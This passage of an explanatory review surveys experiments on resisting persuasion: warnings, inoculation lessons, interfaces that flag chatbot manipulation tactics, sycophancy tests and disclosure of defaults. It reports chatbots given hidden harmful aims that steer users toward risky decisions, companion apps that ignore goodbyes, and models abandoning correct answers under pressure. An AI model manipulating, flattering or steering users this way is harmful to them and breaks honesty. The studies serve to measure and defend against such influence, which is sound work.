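A label can also describe a persuasion tactic. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people real British political ads from Facebook, some of which matched the reader's level of openness to experience, a personality trait. Half of the matching ads had a popup warning that their style seemed tailored to appeal to the reader. Three studies, with 666, 432 and 669 participants, compared how persuasive people rated the ads on a five-point scale.

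| Study | Advantage of matching ads over others | Reduction with a popup |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.215 | 0.026 |
| Second | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| Third | 0.171 | 0.063 |

Only the last reduction was statistically significant, and Carrella and colleagues classed all three as practically zero. That seems a little harsh, because they treated anything up to 0.126 as negligible, and 0.126 is most of the advantage that the popup was supposed to remove. In the third study, the popup's estimated effect was more than a third of that advantage. The warning clearly failed to cancel the benefit of targeting, but it may have reduced it slightly.

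The results were also ratings of the ads, not changes in political opinion. Some people may have read the popup as a recommendation, since it told them that the ad was a good match. The ads came with an explanation that the researchers had learned about people's personalities from their answers to earlier surveys, which is a fairly innocent method.

Warnings about error have worked better, though the results are mixed. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had people diagnose an invented disease by judging whether a picture had more dark or light cells. For the first 60 pictures, a simulated AI offered a diagnosis each time and was always wrong about one kind of picture. Participants then judged another 25 without the AI, to test whether they had picked up its bias.

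In the first experiment, 175 students did the task. Those who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misjudged 13% of the critical pictures while the AI was on. Those who had read nothing about its accuracy misjudged 29%. A third group read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, which is the same information, and misjudged 20%. The difference between the first two groups was statistically significant only in the later part of the AI-assisted phase, and the two groups given accuracy figures did not differ significantly from each other.

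A general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes also worked in the second experiment, with 198 people. It reduced errors on the critical pictures from about 30% to 17% while the AI was on, and from about 28% to 14% afterwards. In the third experiment, with 243 people, the same warning had almost no effect while the AI was on. The error rate on the critical pictures was 32% with the warning and 35% without it, compared with 4% for people who worked alone throughout.

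After the AI was turned off, the figures in the third experiment were 15% for people who had seen the warning, 24% for those who hadn't, and 6% for people who had never had AI help. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning helped people shed the bias, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than those who had worked alone. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so this is weak evidence. Unwarned people also estimated fairly well how often the AI had been wrong, which suggests knowing about its mistakes was not enough to stop them from copying it.

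### Practising before the real thing

A lesson can go further than a warning by giving people practice. The idea comes from inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961. He thought that exposure to weakened arguments might prepare people to resist stronger ones, as a vaccine made from a weakened germ prepares the body. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) applies this to AI literacy and argues that people need to experience AI's failures instead of only reading about them. It cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, in which inoculation also protected people against arguments the treatment had not covered.

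In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built LLMimic, a lesson of about 15 minutes in which people play the part of a language model in training. They first predict the next word, then imitate sample answers, and finally choose which of two answers would score higher. Along the way, they write persuasive messages about losing weight and see how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI.

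Each of the 274 participants then talked with one of three chatbots based on GPT-4o. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money from them for no particular cause, and one helped them book a hotel while promoting certain options as "Featured". The lesson lowered participants' odds of being persuaded by 42%.

Odds are the number of people who say yes divided by the number who say no, so lowering the odds by 42% lowers the number who say yes by less than 42%. In the comparison group, 32.4% agreed to pay the chatbot that had no cause. Lowering the odds by 42% would bring that to about 22%, or about a third fewer people. The result was only just statistically significant, with a confidence interval for the reduction in the odds of 1% to 66%. Participants knew they were not spending real money, and they met the chatbot soon after the lesson, so it is unclear whether the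 lesson would help against a real appeal or how long the benefit lasts.

The lesson raised people's scores on an AI literacy questionnaire, but those scores did not predict who resisted. Trust in AI did not explain the effect either, since it fell by similar amounts after the lesson and after the video. Perhaps practice in writing persuasive messages mattered more than general knowledge. If so, students could learn how language models work, pass a quiz on it, and still be just as easy to persuade. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru in which a short AI literacy lesson did not stop people from relying on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations.

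### What could explain the split

Several things differ at once between these experiments, which makes it tempting to pick one and declare it the reason.

| Experiment | Kind of influence | Subject of the warning | Less influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | Arguments, mostly against the person's view | Hidden motives and one-sidedness | Yes, by about half |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Suggested wording for an essay | Bias | No |
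| Ibrahim and colleagues | Agreement with the person | Flattery | Not detectably |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Arguments for an unfamiliar policy | AI authorship | No |
| Carrella and colleagues | Ads matched to personality | Targeting | Barely |
| Vicente and Matute | Wrong recommendations | Mistakes and bias | In two experiments of three |

Vague wording is unlikely to be the main reason that warnings fail. In their second experiment, Orchinik and Rand told some people exactly which side the chatbot would take. This reduced the shift by 3.50 points, compared with 3.23 for the general warning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment was too small to exclude a moderate advantage for either. Ibrahim and colleagues also found no benefit for behaviour from replacing a bare disclosure with a detailed account of the harm.

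A more promising explanation, which also fits the older theory, is that warnings help when the AI argues against something people already believe. Most people in Orchinik and Rand's experiments had an opinion and faced a chatbot that argued against it, so the warning gave them a reason to defend it. A sycophantic chatbot doesn't challenge people's opinions, and Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm views. The autocomplete experiment fits less well, because many people presumably had views about the death penalty and some must have received suggestions that contradicted them. This explanation is still untested, because no experiment here compared the same warning with and without a chatbot that opposed people's views.

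The same limitation applies to the studies of flattery and self-written text. In the first autocomplete experiment, suggestions had more effect than a list of arguments, but only the second experiment tested warnings, and Dolan's description of it mentions no such list. Ibrahim and colleagues had no unflattering chatbot for comparison. They do cite a 2026 study by Marvel and Ju in which warnings failed to stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions. That counts against the idea that warnings work whenever the subject is politics.

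Timing doesn't seem to explain why some warnings work better than others either. Williams-Ceci wondered whether a warning has to appear alongside the biased suggestions to have any effect. But the sycophancy banner stayed on screen throughout, and Carrella and colleagues placed their popup on the ad itself, and both were less successful than Orchinik and Rand's warning, which came before the conversation started.

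Even a warning that works may not help people tell good influence from bad. Fan and colleagues found that people who had taken the lesson were persuaded less often in all three scenarios, including the appeal for Save the Children. Among those who agreed to pay, people who had taken the lesson offered more to the charity and less to the chatbot with no cause. This hints at better judgment, but the money was imaginary and the comparison leaves out everyone who refused. Orchinik and Rand tested their warning only against attempts to change political attitudes. People who read it might discount a chatbot just as readily when it correctly tells them a conspiracy theory is false.

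## Pushing back during a conversation with an AI

A warning at the start of a conversation leaves people to spot the influence themselves once it begins. Software could instead point it out as it happens, and people can also object, rephrase their question or ask someone else. In one test, such software cut a chatbot's influence by about three-quarters, but the software had information that no ordinary user would have. There is less evidence on what people can do unaided, and much of it comes from studies that measured the chatbot's replies instead of the user's beliefs.

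### An interface that names the tactics

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) gave 488 Americans a chatbot adviser with a harmful hidden aim. People first rated how true they thought eight statements were, from 0 to 100, then chose a topic from those they had rated low. The adviser nudged people who asked about managing money, for example, towards high-risk decisions. It could use 17 tactics, including flattery and appeals to authority. Each person sent it between seven and ten messages.

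For 238 of these people, the chat window also included an interface called DISARM. After the adviser's third reply, they saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, followed by a short tutorial. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply showed whether the pressure was emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant phrase and brought up the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. DISARM also included a summary of the whole conversation, modelled on a nutrition label. An earlier version kept a detailed panel open beside the chat, but the 12 people who tried that version rarely used the panel.

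Without DISARM, people moved 15.3 points towards the belief the adviser was promoting. With it, they moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. After allowing for differences between topics, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction was 7.9 to 16.3 points. As with Orchinik and Rand's warning, the 78% figure may be too low because of ordinary drift in people's answers, or too high because people who knew about the manipulation were reluctant to admit it had worked.

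People's confidence in their answers rose by about 11 points in both groups, even though one group's answers had barely moved on average and the other's had moved a lot. Feeling surer after a conversation is therefore a poor guide to whether it influenced you.

DISARM also lowered people's trust in the adviser more than their intention to follow the advice. On a seven-point scale, belief in the adviser's good intentions was 3.5 with DISARM and 5.0 without it, while the intention to act on at least some of the advice was 3.2 with DISARM and 4.2 without it. People aren't necessarily wrong to follow some advice from an adviser they distrust, since an adviser with bad motives can still say some sensible things.

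At the end, the researchers told everyone about the hidden aim. Among people who hadn't used DISARM, the intention to follow the advice then fell from 4.2 to 3.6, still above the 3.2 that DISARM users had reported before they were told. Learning about manipulation while it is happening may therefore work better than learning about it afterwards, although the researchers did not test this comparison.

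### What people said back

Smith and colleagues sorted all 1,927 messages from the DISARM group into 16 types, some of which overlap. The last column shows how strongly each broad kind of reply was associated with a shift towards the adviser's aim. A positive figure means that people who gave that kind of reply more often tended to shift further.

| Kind of reply | Share of messages | What people did | Correlation with shift |
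|---|---|---|---|
| No resistance | 40.5% | Carried on normally (38.8%), gave a very short reply (10.1%) | +0.28 |
| Arguing with the content | 28.4% | Questioned the reasoning (12.7%), said it didn't fit their situation or values (12.0%), gave a counter-example (3.9%), asked for proof (1.1%) | −0.13 |
| Redirecting the assistant | 24.0% | Asked for something more specific (11.8%), refused a suggestion (6.6%), asked for alternatives or the other side (5.5%), objected to a style of argument (1.0%) | −0.13 |
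| Expressing a feeling | 7.0% | Disbelief (5.4%), discomfort (1.0%), hostility (0.7%) | −0.22 |
| Challenging its motives | 4.6% | Pointed out a pattern of steering (3.2%), asked if it was manipulating them (1.1%), told it to stop (0.4%) | −0.08 |

Even with DISARM running, people disputed the adviser's claims about six times as often as they questioned why it was making them. The share of messages without resistance may be higher than 40.5%, because nearly half of the "redirecting" messages asked for something more specific. The researchers' example is a request for the names of particular stocks or funds. If an adviser is pushing risky investments, that request looks more like going along with the adviser than resisting.

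The correlations are weak. The strongest, 0.28, accounts for about 8% of the variation in how far people shifted. The correlation for challenging motives could easily be due to chance, and the one for redirecting was no longer significant when the researchers reanalysed the data using ranks.

They also can't show that any kind of reply protects people, because people chose their own replies. Suppose Dina distrusts all financial advice, while her brother already likes the idea of buying some shares. Dina argues with the adviser and doesn't change her mind. Her brother thanks it, and his belief shifts by 20 points. If they had swapped replies, their beliefs might still have ended up where they did. Being persuaded could also change how people reply, since someone the adviser has just persuaded has little left to argue about.

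Smith and colleagues told the adviser to back off when someone resisted, so pushing back may have changed what people heard next, and a real chatbot might not do the same. They also sorted only the DISARM group's messages, so the results can't show whether the tags made people push back more. To test the effect of pushing back properly, researchers could tell a random half of the users to do something like ask for proof, then compare their beliefs with everyone else's.

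### Detecting manipulation from the outside

Before each reply, the adviser in DISARM wrote a plan that named any tactic and aim it was about to use. The interface read this plan, so DISARM did not have to detect the tactics or aims itself. A company with something to hide would not share such a plan.

Smith and colleagues also had a language model try to identify the tactics from the text alone. They measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the researchers each labelled 100 replies, and the model's agreement with them never exceeded 0.11. The two researchers' agreement with each other was only 0.35 to 0.49, so a better model might not solve the problem. Sincere praise and calculated flattery can use the same words, and the plan shows which one a reply contains.

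Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, had more success with a detector that analyzed only the conversation. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that used ten dark patterns, which are designs that lead people to make choices they would not otherwise make. In one pattern, the chatbot described one hotel warmly and a competing hotel in a single flat sentence. In some groups, when the detector found a dark pattern, an animated dog barked and the person saw a prompt to think again.

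People who received prompts they could dismiss went along with 54% of the chatbot's attempts to steer them, compared with 72% for people who had no help. Half of those without help chose the more expensive, lower-rated hotel, compared with 13% of those with the dog. However, the study had no group with an honest chatbot, and people would probably have accepted some of the suggestions anyway. Their choices also had no real consequences.

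This detector agreed with the researchers' script on about 80% of replies. It had an easier job than the one Smith and colleagues tried, because it looked for five fairly blunt patterns, such as a chatbot claiming to remember the smell of bread, whereas Smith and colleagues had deliberately made their adviser subtle. Even so, an average person in the most successful group would have received about four alerts on replies where the script had no dark pattern, and about nine where it did. If roughly a third of alerts are false, people might learn to ignore them or to distrust good advice.

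A second version of the dog required people to write an answer to each prompt, and a third briefed them beforehand. People followed 63% of the steers with the second version and about 60% with the third, but neither figure differed significantly from the 72% without help. Each group had only 30 people, which is too few to establish which version is best.

The dog's prompts changed people's choices without making them noticeably better at recognizing manipulation. Four-fifths of all participants never flagged a dark pattern, and people followed 77% of the suggestions that came with flattery but flagged only 4% of them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues warn that a monitor that changes people's choices without their awareness is itself a kind of persuader. They call for independent audits of both the monitor and the chatbot.

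Smith and colleagues worry that such tools could become a "protective honeypot", reassuring people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot when they would do better to leave. Their experiment can't show how often this would happen, because every participant had to send at least seven messages.

### Steering on and giving in

Someone who pushes back without any tool can face two opposite problems. The chatbot may keep steering them whatever they say. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) collected 1,200 replies from companion apps to users who were saying goodbye, and one of the tactics it lists is to carry on as though the user had not said goodbye. The chatbot may instead give in and drop a correct answer because the user insists, which leaves the user worse informed.

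It can be hard to tell from a single reply why a chatbot has given way. A chatbot that says "you're right" may be responding to a good point, flattering the user, or retreating for one message before trying something else, as Smith and colleagues' adviser was supposed to do. If it changes its answer when the user has offered no new reason, that is a clue that something other than evidence caused the change.

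Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, measured how often eight current models gave in to a user. Another language model played the user, and it repeated requests, cited personal experience or pushed back over five messages and five replies. Across 390 conversations designed to elicit sycophancy, the models' failure rates ranged from 26% to 64%. The most common failure was abandoning a well-supported position under pressure, which happened in 33% of the conversations on average.

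A standing instruction to put accuracy first cut that to 5%. It reduced sycophancy in all eight models, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's overall failure rate fell from 64% to 7%. The instruction didn't seem to make the models resist valid corrections, since the judge, another language model, never penalized one for failing to change its position when the user supplied good evidence. But it did make them colder. In 110 other conversations that tested whether a model acknowledged the user's feelings, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 42%.

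A different instruction, which also asked for warmth, reduced sycophancy by about half or more in the four models that received it, without making them colder. Pulipaka and colleagues adjusted its wording to do well on their own test, so it might be less effective elsewhere.

Users can write similar instructions into a chatbot's settings. One instruction in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tells the model not to change its answer "merely because the user pushes back". *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that about 8% of the discussions it analysed were about custom prompts or instructions to reduce sycophancy. Some people chose a different personality in the settings, and others moved to another chatbot. Some were pleased with the results, but these are their own impressions.

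Such instructions may matter most for personal advice. The software developer Simon Willison quotes figures from Anthropic, which found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked its chatbot, Claude, for personal guidance. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality.

Users may also get less sycophantic answers by asking a question instead of stating a view. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) took 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and rewrote each as statements of varying certainty. Three models showed almost no sycophancy when answering the questions. They were more sycophantic when the user expressed a belief than when the user made a plain statement, and more still when the user claimed to be convinced. Telling a model to turn the user's statement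 into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic.

Presumably this works because a question doesn't reveal which answer the user would like. The result also follows partly from how excessive agreement is measured, since a model can hardly agree too much with someone who hasn't given an opinion. But a user who wants an honest answer still has reason to hide the one they prefer.

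Users can also ask the AI for the other side. This should help if the model is merely too agreeable, because the user has now asked for disagreement. But a model that is steering the user can provide weak counter-arguments. In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) propose chatbots that show several personas with different views at once, so that users don't have to ask for them. They note that researchers mostly evaluate work on AI with multiple viewpoints through automated scores or expert ratings, without real users. The personas would also typically run on the same model, so they could all have the same blind spots.

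The studies by Pulipaka and colleagues and by Dubois and colleagues measured what models wrote, not what people went on to believe. Given the earlier experiments on sycophantic advice, a less flattering reply probably does less to convince people that they were in the right. There is less reason to think that pushing back works against hidden aims, because a user's instruction may do little if a company has told its chatbot to steer users.

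### Second opinions

Consulting another adviser helps most when the advisers make different mistakes. Suppose three advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated. The majority will be right about 78% of the time, and with five advisers about 84%. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right only 70% of the time, however many advisers there are.

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested panels of AI advisers with 348 people, who had to predict, for example, whether a stranger earned more than $50,000 a year. Each adviser was a simple program that was right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote its explanations. People were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further gain. When the advisers largely agreed, people followed them too readily. One dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement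 confused people.

Agreement between chatbots can therefore persuade people more than it should. If Dina gives two chatbots her side of a quarrel with her sister and both flatter her, the second chatbot's agreement is no further evidence that she is right. She would learn more from the second chatbot if she described the quarrel without revealing which sister she was.

*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found that letting people request second opinions could make them less likely to accept an AI's wrong answers, without making them reject more of its right ones. This worked only when the second opinions agreed with the AI fairly often. The researchers suggest that people asked more often when the AI was wrong, and that frequent agreement kept bad second opinions from leading them to abandon correct answers. The AI in this experiment wasn't trying to manipulate anyone, and one that was might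 discourage people from asking at all.

The second opinion could also come from a person. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) compared people who discussed a donation with an AI, with another person or with nobody. Final donations did not differ between the groups, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a person would undo an AI's influence. Participants rated more sycophantic advisers, human or AI, as less manipulative, so someone looking for an honest second opinion might choose whoever agrees with them most.

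### Writing down a view first

Trainee teachers who chose a plan before seeing the AI's recommendation were less swayed by bad advice, as the section on warnings described. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite similar results for other one-off decisions. They also cite a study in which three ways of making people stop and think did not reduce how much AI recommendations biased their judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

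Recording an opinion beforehand is not enough by itself to prevent undue influence. Everyone in the DISARM experiment rated the statement before the conversation, yet the ratings of those without the interface still moved 15 points. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants also made their own prediction before seeing advice, and panels that agreed still influenced them too much.

The trainee teachers had to give a reason as well as a choice, which may explain the difference. A reason gives people something to compare with the AI's argument, whereas they can easily revise a rating from 35 to 50 out of 100 without noticing that anything has been lost. A simple experiment could test this by asking one group to write down a number and another to write down a number and a reason, then having both groups talk to the same persuasive chatbot.

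## Resisting nudges and manipulative interface design

Interfaces often steer people without the arguments a persuasive chatbot would use, for example by ticking a box in advance or making the "accept" button bigger than the "decline" button. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the word "nudge" for features of a choice that predictably change what people do without ruling out any option or changing prices much. In most experiments, telling people about a nudge did little to weaken it. Asking them to write down reasons before choosing worked better, cutting the effect of one kind of nudge by nearly half.

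### How a screen steers a choice

One way the auction site where Dina is bidding on her Seiko can steer her is by setting a default, the outcome if she does nothing. For example, a box that is already ticked might sign her up for daily alerts. *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (Steffel, Williams and Pogacar, 2016) gives several reasons why defaults work. Leaving the box alone is easier than deciding, and people may take the default as a recommendation. They also use it as a reference point, so they think first of reasons to keep it and care more about what they would lose by switching than what they would gain.

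The site also chooses the order in which it lists watches. *Hypernudge* (Yeung, 2016) points out that people are free to go through every search result but usually look at only the first page or two. Friction means extra steps on a path the company would rather people didn't take. The US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in 2023, alleging that it had deliberately made Prime complicated to cancel. *Designed to Deceive* (University of Chicago Department of Computer Science) reports that the case ended in a $2.5 billion settlement. A social cue, such as "14 people are watching this item", shows Dina what others are doing, which may be useful but also hurries her.

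"Hypernudge" is Yeung's term for a nudge that a system keeps adjusting to each person. Yeung compares Google Maps with a speed hump, which slows an ambulance as much as a speeding teenager. If a driver ignores a turn that Google Maps suggests, the app works out a new route from the car's current position. A hypernudge responds to the person's latest behaviour and to trends across all users. It also sends data back to the company, which can use the data for other purposes.

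If Dina ignores the number of people watching an auction but bids sooner when the page has a countdown clock, the site can show her more clocks. Her resistance to one nudge helps the system choose the next. Adaptive nudges are also harder to disclose, because it is easier to explain one pre-ticked box in a notice than a design that differs between users and may change by tomorrow. Yeung argues that notice and consent are not enough to make such techniques legitimate. The experiments on disclosure mostly used fixed nudges, so they can't show how well people would resist one that adapts to their resistance.

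### Telling people about a default

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, asked Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a form stating what medical care someone wants if they are dying and too ill to say. It covered five treatments, such as a feeding tube. Some forms had answers already ticked to accept treatments that prolong life, and others had answers ticked to refuse those treatments for the sake of comfort. Some participants learned before they started that the ticked answers were defaults and that other participants had the opposite ones. The rest learned this afterwards.

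Among people who had not yet been told about the default, an average of 46.9% chose comfort when it was the default and 30.2% when prolonging life was, a gap of about 17 points. Among those told beforehand, the figures were 50.7% and 41.2%, a gap of about 10 points. The default still had an effect after disclosure, as Loewenstein and colleagues emphasise, but the estimated effect was about two-fifths smaller, and they accept that the warning may have weakened it.

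The forms also asked about people's overall goal. More than three-quarters chose comfort over a longer life whichever form they had, and the default had no detectable effect. Perhaps people with a settled preference are harder to nudge, but defaults did affect the overall goal in another study, where seriously ill patients completed real directives.

Steffel and colleagues found less evidence that disclosure helps. In one experiment, they offered free hot chocolate to 210 people at an American university. Without a disclosure, everyone took whipped cream when it was the default, and 6% did when they had to ask for it. When a sign explained the default and its purpose, the figures were 90% and 2%. In another, 429 online workers could do up to ten extra surveys for two cents each. They completed an average of 9.6 surveys when the extras were included by default and 7.0 when they had to add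 them. Disclosure did not significantly change that difference.

Disclosure did improve people's opinion of whoever set the default. In a third experiment, 817 people imagined renting from a landlord who wanted them to choose energy-saving upgrades. They were more willing to deal with the landlord again when he explained the default's influence before they chose than when he explained it afterwards. Yet they followed the default just as much, even when he admitted that he wanted a tax break. A company that discloses its defaults may therefore earn goodwill without losing influence.

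Most of these choices cost people little or nothing. In a 2018 laboratory study, Hendrik Bruns and colleagues used a default that donated €8 of each participant's €10 sign-up fee. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reports that disclosure had no significant effect on donations and did not make people feel more pressured or manipulated. Michaelsen's review includes only one study of a default with real consequences in which disclosure weakened the nudge. There, the share of people donating part of a 50-cent bonus fell from 62% to 50%.

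*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 117 results from 23 publications, with 15,855 participants. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than undisclosed ones, by 0.12 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23), but this difference is uncertain. Two corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results, made the estimate slightly negative and possibly zero, while a third raised it to 0.40. The difference also disappeared when the researchers used only studies that included a group with no nudge.

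Of the 117 results, 103 were about defaults, and only two came from field studies. The collection also leaves out the experiment on advance directives, in which disclosure seemed to weaken the default. It is good evidence that disclosure doesn't usually eliminate a default's effect in low-stakes online studies, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of nudges or other settings.

Some disclosures made people more compliant. Paunov, Wänke and Vogel (2019), in *Transparency effects on policy compliance*, found that fewer people opted out when the disclosure came unprompted, perhaps because people who had to find out for themselves felt deceived. But Michaelsen points out that many participants depend on researchers for payment and that the nudged behaviour often helps the researcher. One disclosure was closer to a plea than a warning, because it told people that going along with the nudge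 would guarantee that the study met its objectives.

### Why a disclosed default can keep its effect

The simplest explanation is that many people miss the disclosure. In several studies, at most half of the participants correctly answered a multiple-choice question about it. In two others, about a third of people noticed a preselected option when there was no disclosure, and almost 60% noticed it when there was one.

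Suppose a default moves people who don't notice it by 20 points and doesn't move anyone who does. If the share who notice it rose from a third to 60%, its average effect would fall from about 13 points to 8, a drop that would be easy to miss in a small experiment. However, Michaelsen cites a few studies that checked whether people understood the nudge and found signs that those who did made much the same choices as others.

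Someone who understands a default may keep it because they agree with it, don't care, or find opting out too much trouble. Steffel and colleagues suggest that people may also want to correct for a default's influence but not know how, because it has already drawn their attention to its advantages. Different changes to an experiment would help distinguish these explanations.

| Possible reason | Change to the experiment | Result if the reason is right |
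|---|---|---|
| They agree with the default | Ask again weeks later on a blank form | They choose the same option |
| They don't care | Raise the stakes | The default's effect shrinks |
| Opting out is too much trouble | Make keeping and changing the default equally easy | The effect shrinks |
| The default directs their attention | Have them consider both options before choosing | The effect shrinks |

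Loewenstein and colleagues' experiment suggests that effort doesn't fully explain why defaults work. After all participants had learned about the defaults, they filled in the form again with no option preselected. Among those who had only just found out, the original default still produced an 11-point gap, even though changing an answer now took no more work than repeating it. Participants also knew that others had started with the opposite default, so they had little reason to see their own as advice. The default may have changed what they wanted, or they may have repeated their answers to be consistent. Waiting weeks before giving people the blank form would better distinguish these explanations.

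Steffel and colleagues tested the last explanation in the table more directly. Participants all read a disclosure and imagined choosing among 14 apartment upgrades. Making upgrades the default increased the number chosen by 4.4 among people who only read the disclosure, but by 2.4 among those who first wrote down why they might prefer the standard or upgraded version of each item. Making people wait at least 60 seconds to think did not help, so the benefit seems to come from what people think about rather than from slowing down.

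The analysis included only about 280 people from the writing group, compared with about 400 who just read the disclosure. Some of those asked to write may have given up, leaving a group that was more careful to begin with. Another experiment, with 390 people, avoids this problem because everyone wrote reasons, some before choosing and some after. The default added 2.0 upgrades for people who wrote first and 3.5 for those who chose first.

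This fits the result for the trainee teachers in the previous section, who gave a reason before seeing the AI's advice. Writing 14 notes is also a lot of work, so few people will do it before renting a flat, and even fewer before closing a cookie banner.

### When the design is meant to mislead

Many nudges steer people towards something they might well want, such as a bigger pension. Dark patterns are manipulative designs. The chatbots in the previous section expressed them in words, but they are more often buttons and forms. In a 2021 paper, Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested dark patterns by offering people a fake identity-theft protection plan. Participants believed their own money was at stake, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*.

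Strahilevitz (2022) reported that 11% of people accepted the plan with an ordinary design, 26% with a mild dark pattern and 42% with an aggressive one. If people who quit the experiment count as refusing, the last two figures fall to 25% and 37%. This implies that roughly one person in eight quit when shown the aggressive design, and very few quit when shown the mild one. Quitting is an effective way to refuse, but most people stayed, and the aggressive design still produced more than three times as many sign-ups as the ordinary one.

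People who saw the mild design were also less likely to react with anger, according to the University of Chicago Law School, so a company that wants customers to come back may do better with a design that tricks fewer of them. Complaints are also a poor guide to which designs influence people, since a mild one can more than double sign-ups without provoking much anger.

Perhaps people would resist dark patterns if they were paying attention and wanted to. Strahilevitz, Matthew Kugler, Marshini Chetty and Chirag Mahapatra tested this with a mock streaming site and more than 1,700 participants, who made six privacy choices as they signed up. The researchers told half of them to choose the most private option every time, and the other half to choose as they normally would. Some participants saw dark patterns that made the private option less prominent, required extra clicks to select it, preselected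 the less private one, or kept asking them to reconsider.

Having a privacy goal gave people some protection, but many still gave up data when faced with dark patterns. This bears on the explanations in the table because the participants had been told to resist, so the designs can't have worked only because people agreed with sharing their data. They may still have hurried, since the researchers had set the goal. But someone signing up to watch a film probably pays even less attention to the privacy settings.

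Recognising a dark pattern isn't enough to protect people from it. In *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it*, Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues (2021) found that people could recognise such designs but had only a vague idea of how the designs might harm them. The ability to spot them was related to self-protection, but that doesn't show which causes which. People who already protect their privacy may have had more practice at spotting tricks.

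By contrast, Poonsiriwong and colleagues' barking dog changed people's choices without making them better at recognising manipulation, so a quiz on dark patterns would be a poor test of whether a tool or training course works. Manipulative designs are harder to point out in chatbots. A company can remove a pre-ticked box once a regulator objects, but a companion app that keeps talking after its user says goodbye makes it harder to leave using only ordinary sentences.

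Strahilevitz takes the streaming results as support for regulation. In ongoing research on California's rules against dark patterns, he and others have found that the rules are working, but that companies exploit gaps in them and invent designs regulators hadn't foreseen.

### Doing the opposite

In 1966, the psychologist Jack Brehm described reactance, a response to threats to one's freedom. People who feel pushed want to reassert their freedom to choose, and one way to do that is to refuse whatever the other side wants. If you refuse something because a company wants you to have it, the company is still influencing your choice, even though your refusal can look like successful resistance.

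Suppose 30% of tenants would pay for a better kitchen if the landlord offered both kitchens neutrally, and 50% pay when the better one is the default. If disclosing the nudge brings the figure back to 30%, tenants are choosing as they would have under a neutral offer, at least on average. If it brings the figure down to 15%, the landlord has still changed what they choose. Even at 30%, some tenants might have refused out of annoyance a kitchen they wanted, while others kept one they didn't want. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a group without the nudge, and preferably a record of what each person wanted beforehand.

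In one of Steffel and colleagues' experiments, 779 people chose upgrades for an imagined apartment. They chose an average of 4.9 premium upgrades when the landlord disclosed how he hoped to influence them, and 6.1 when he didn't. The drop was similar whether the upgrades were included by default or tenants had to add them. When tenants had to add them, the default already steered people away from upgrades, so correcting for its influence would have meant choosing more, but people chose fewer.

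People seem to have reacted against the landlord's wishes rather than the default's influence. Disclosure did not make them choose fewer environmentally friendly upgrades, so the reaction depended on who stood to benefit. That may be sensible, since a salesman's eagerness is a reason to check whether the product is worth the money. But it may also have put some people off an upgrade they would have enjoyed.

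Most disclosures about defaults don't seem to provoke this reaction. In *Nudging* (2023), an experiment with 623 people that controlled for reactance, more people kept the default when they knew about it. The increase appeared only among people who took longer to decide, so it wasn't just carelessness. Michaelsen suggests that people's response to disclosure will depend heavily on whether the nudge fits their values and interests. One study in the review did find that disclosure weakened the effect of a social cue when the cue encouraged people to choose a riskier lottery.

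Reactance is also a weak defence against a system that learns. If Dina reliably does the opposite of what the auction site recommends, her behaviour is as predictable as that of someone who always obeys. The site could get her to buy one watch by recommending a different one, and its software could learn that this raises sales without anyone at the company having thought of it.

### Setting your own defaults

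If defaults still influence people who know about them, people can also use defaults to influence themselves. Arranging one's own choices in advance is called self-nudging. Dina could switch off autoplay, set time limits on her apps, sort watches by price instead of by "recommended", or leave her phone to charge in the kitchen overnight. Her reluctance to change a setting would then help her keep to the choices she made.

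The disclosure experiments are mildly encouraging about self-imposed defaults, because people who set a default for themselves know it is there. But this evidence is indirect, since in nearly all the studies with real consequences, the researchers set the default and participants could not choose their own. A self-imposed default is also easy to undo. Dina can turn autoplay off on Sunday, when she is thinking about her sleep, and turn it back on at midnight on Monday.

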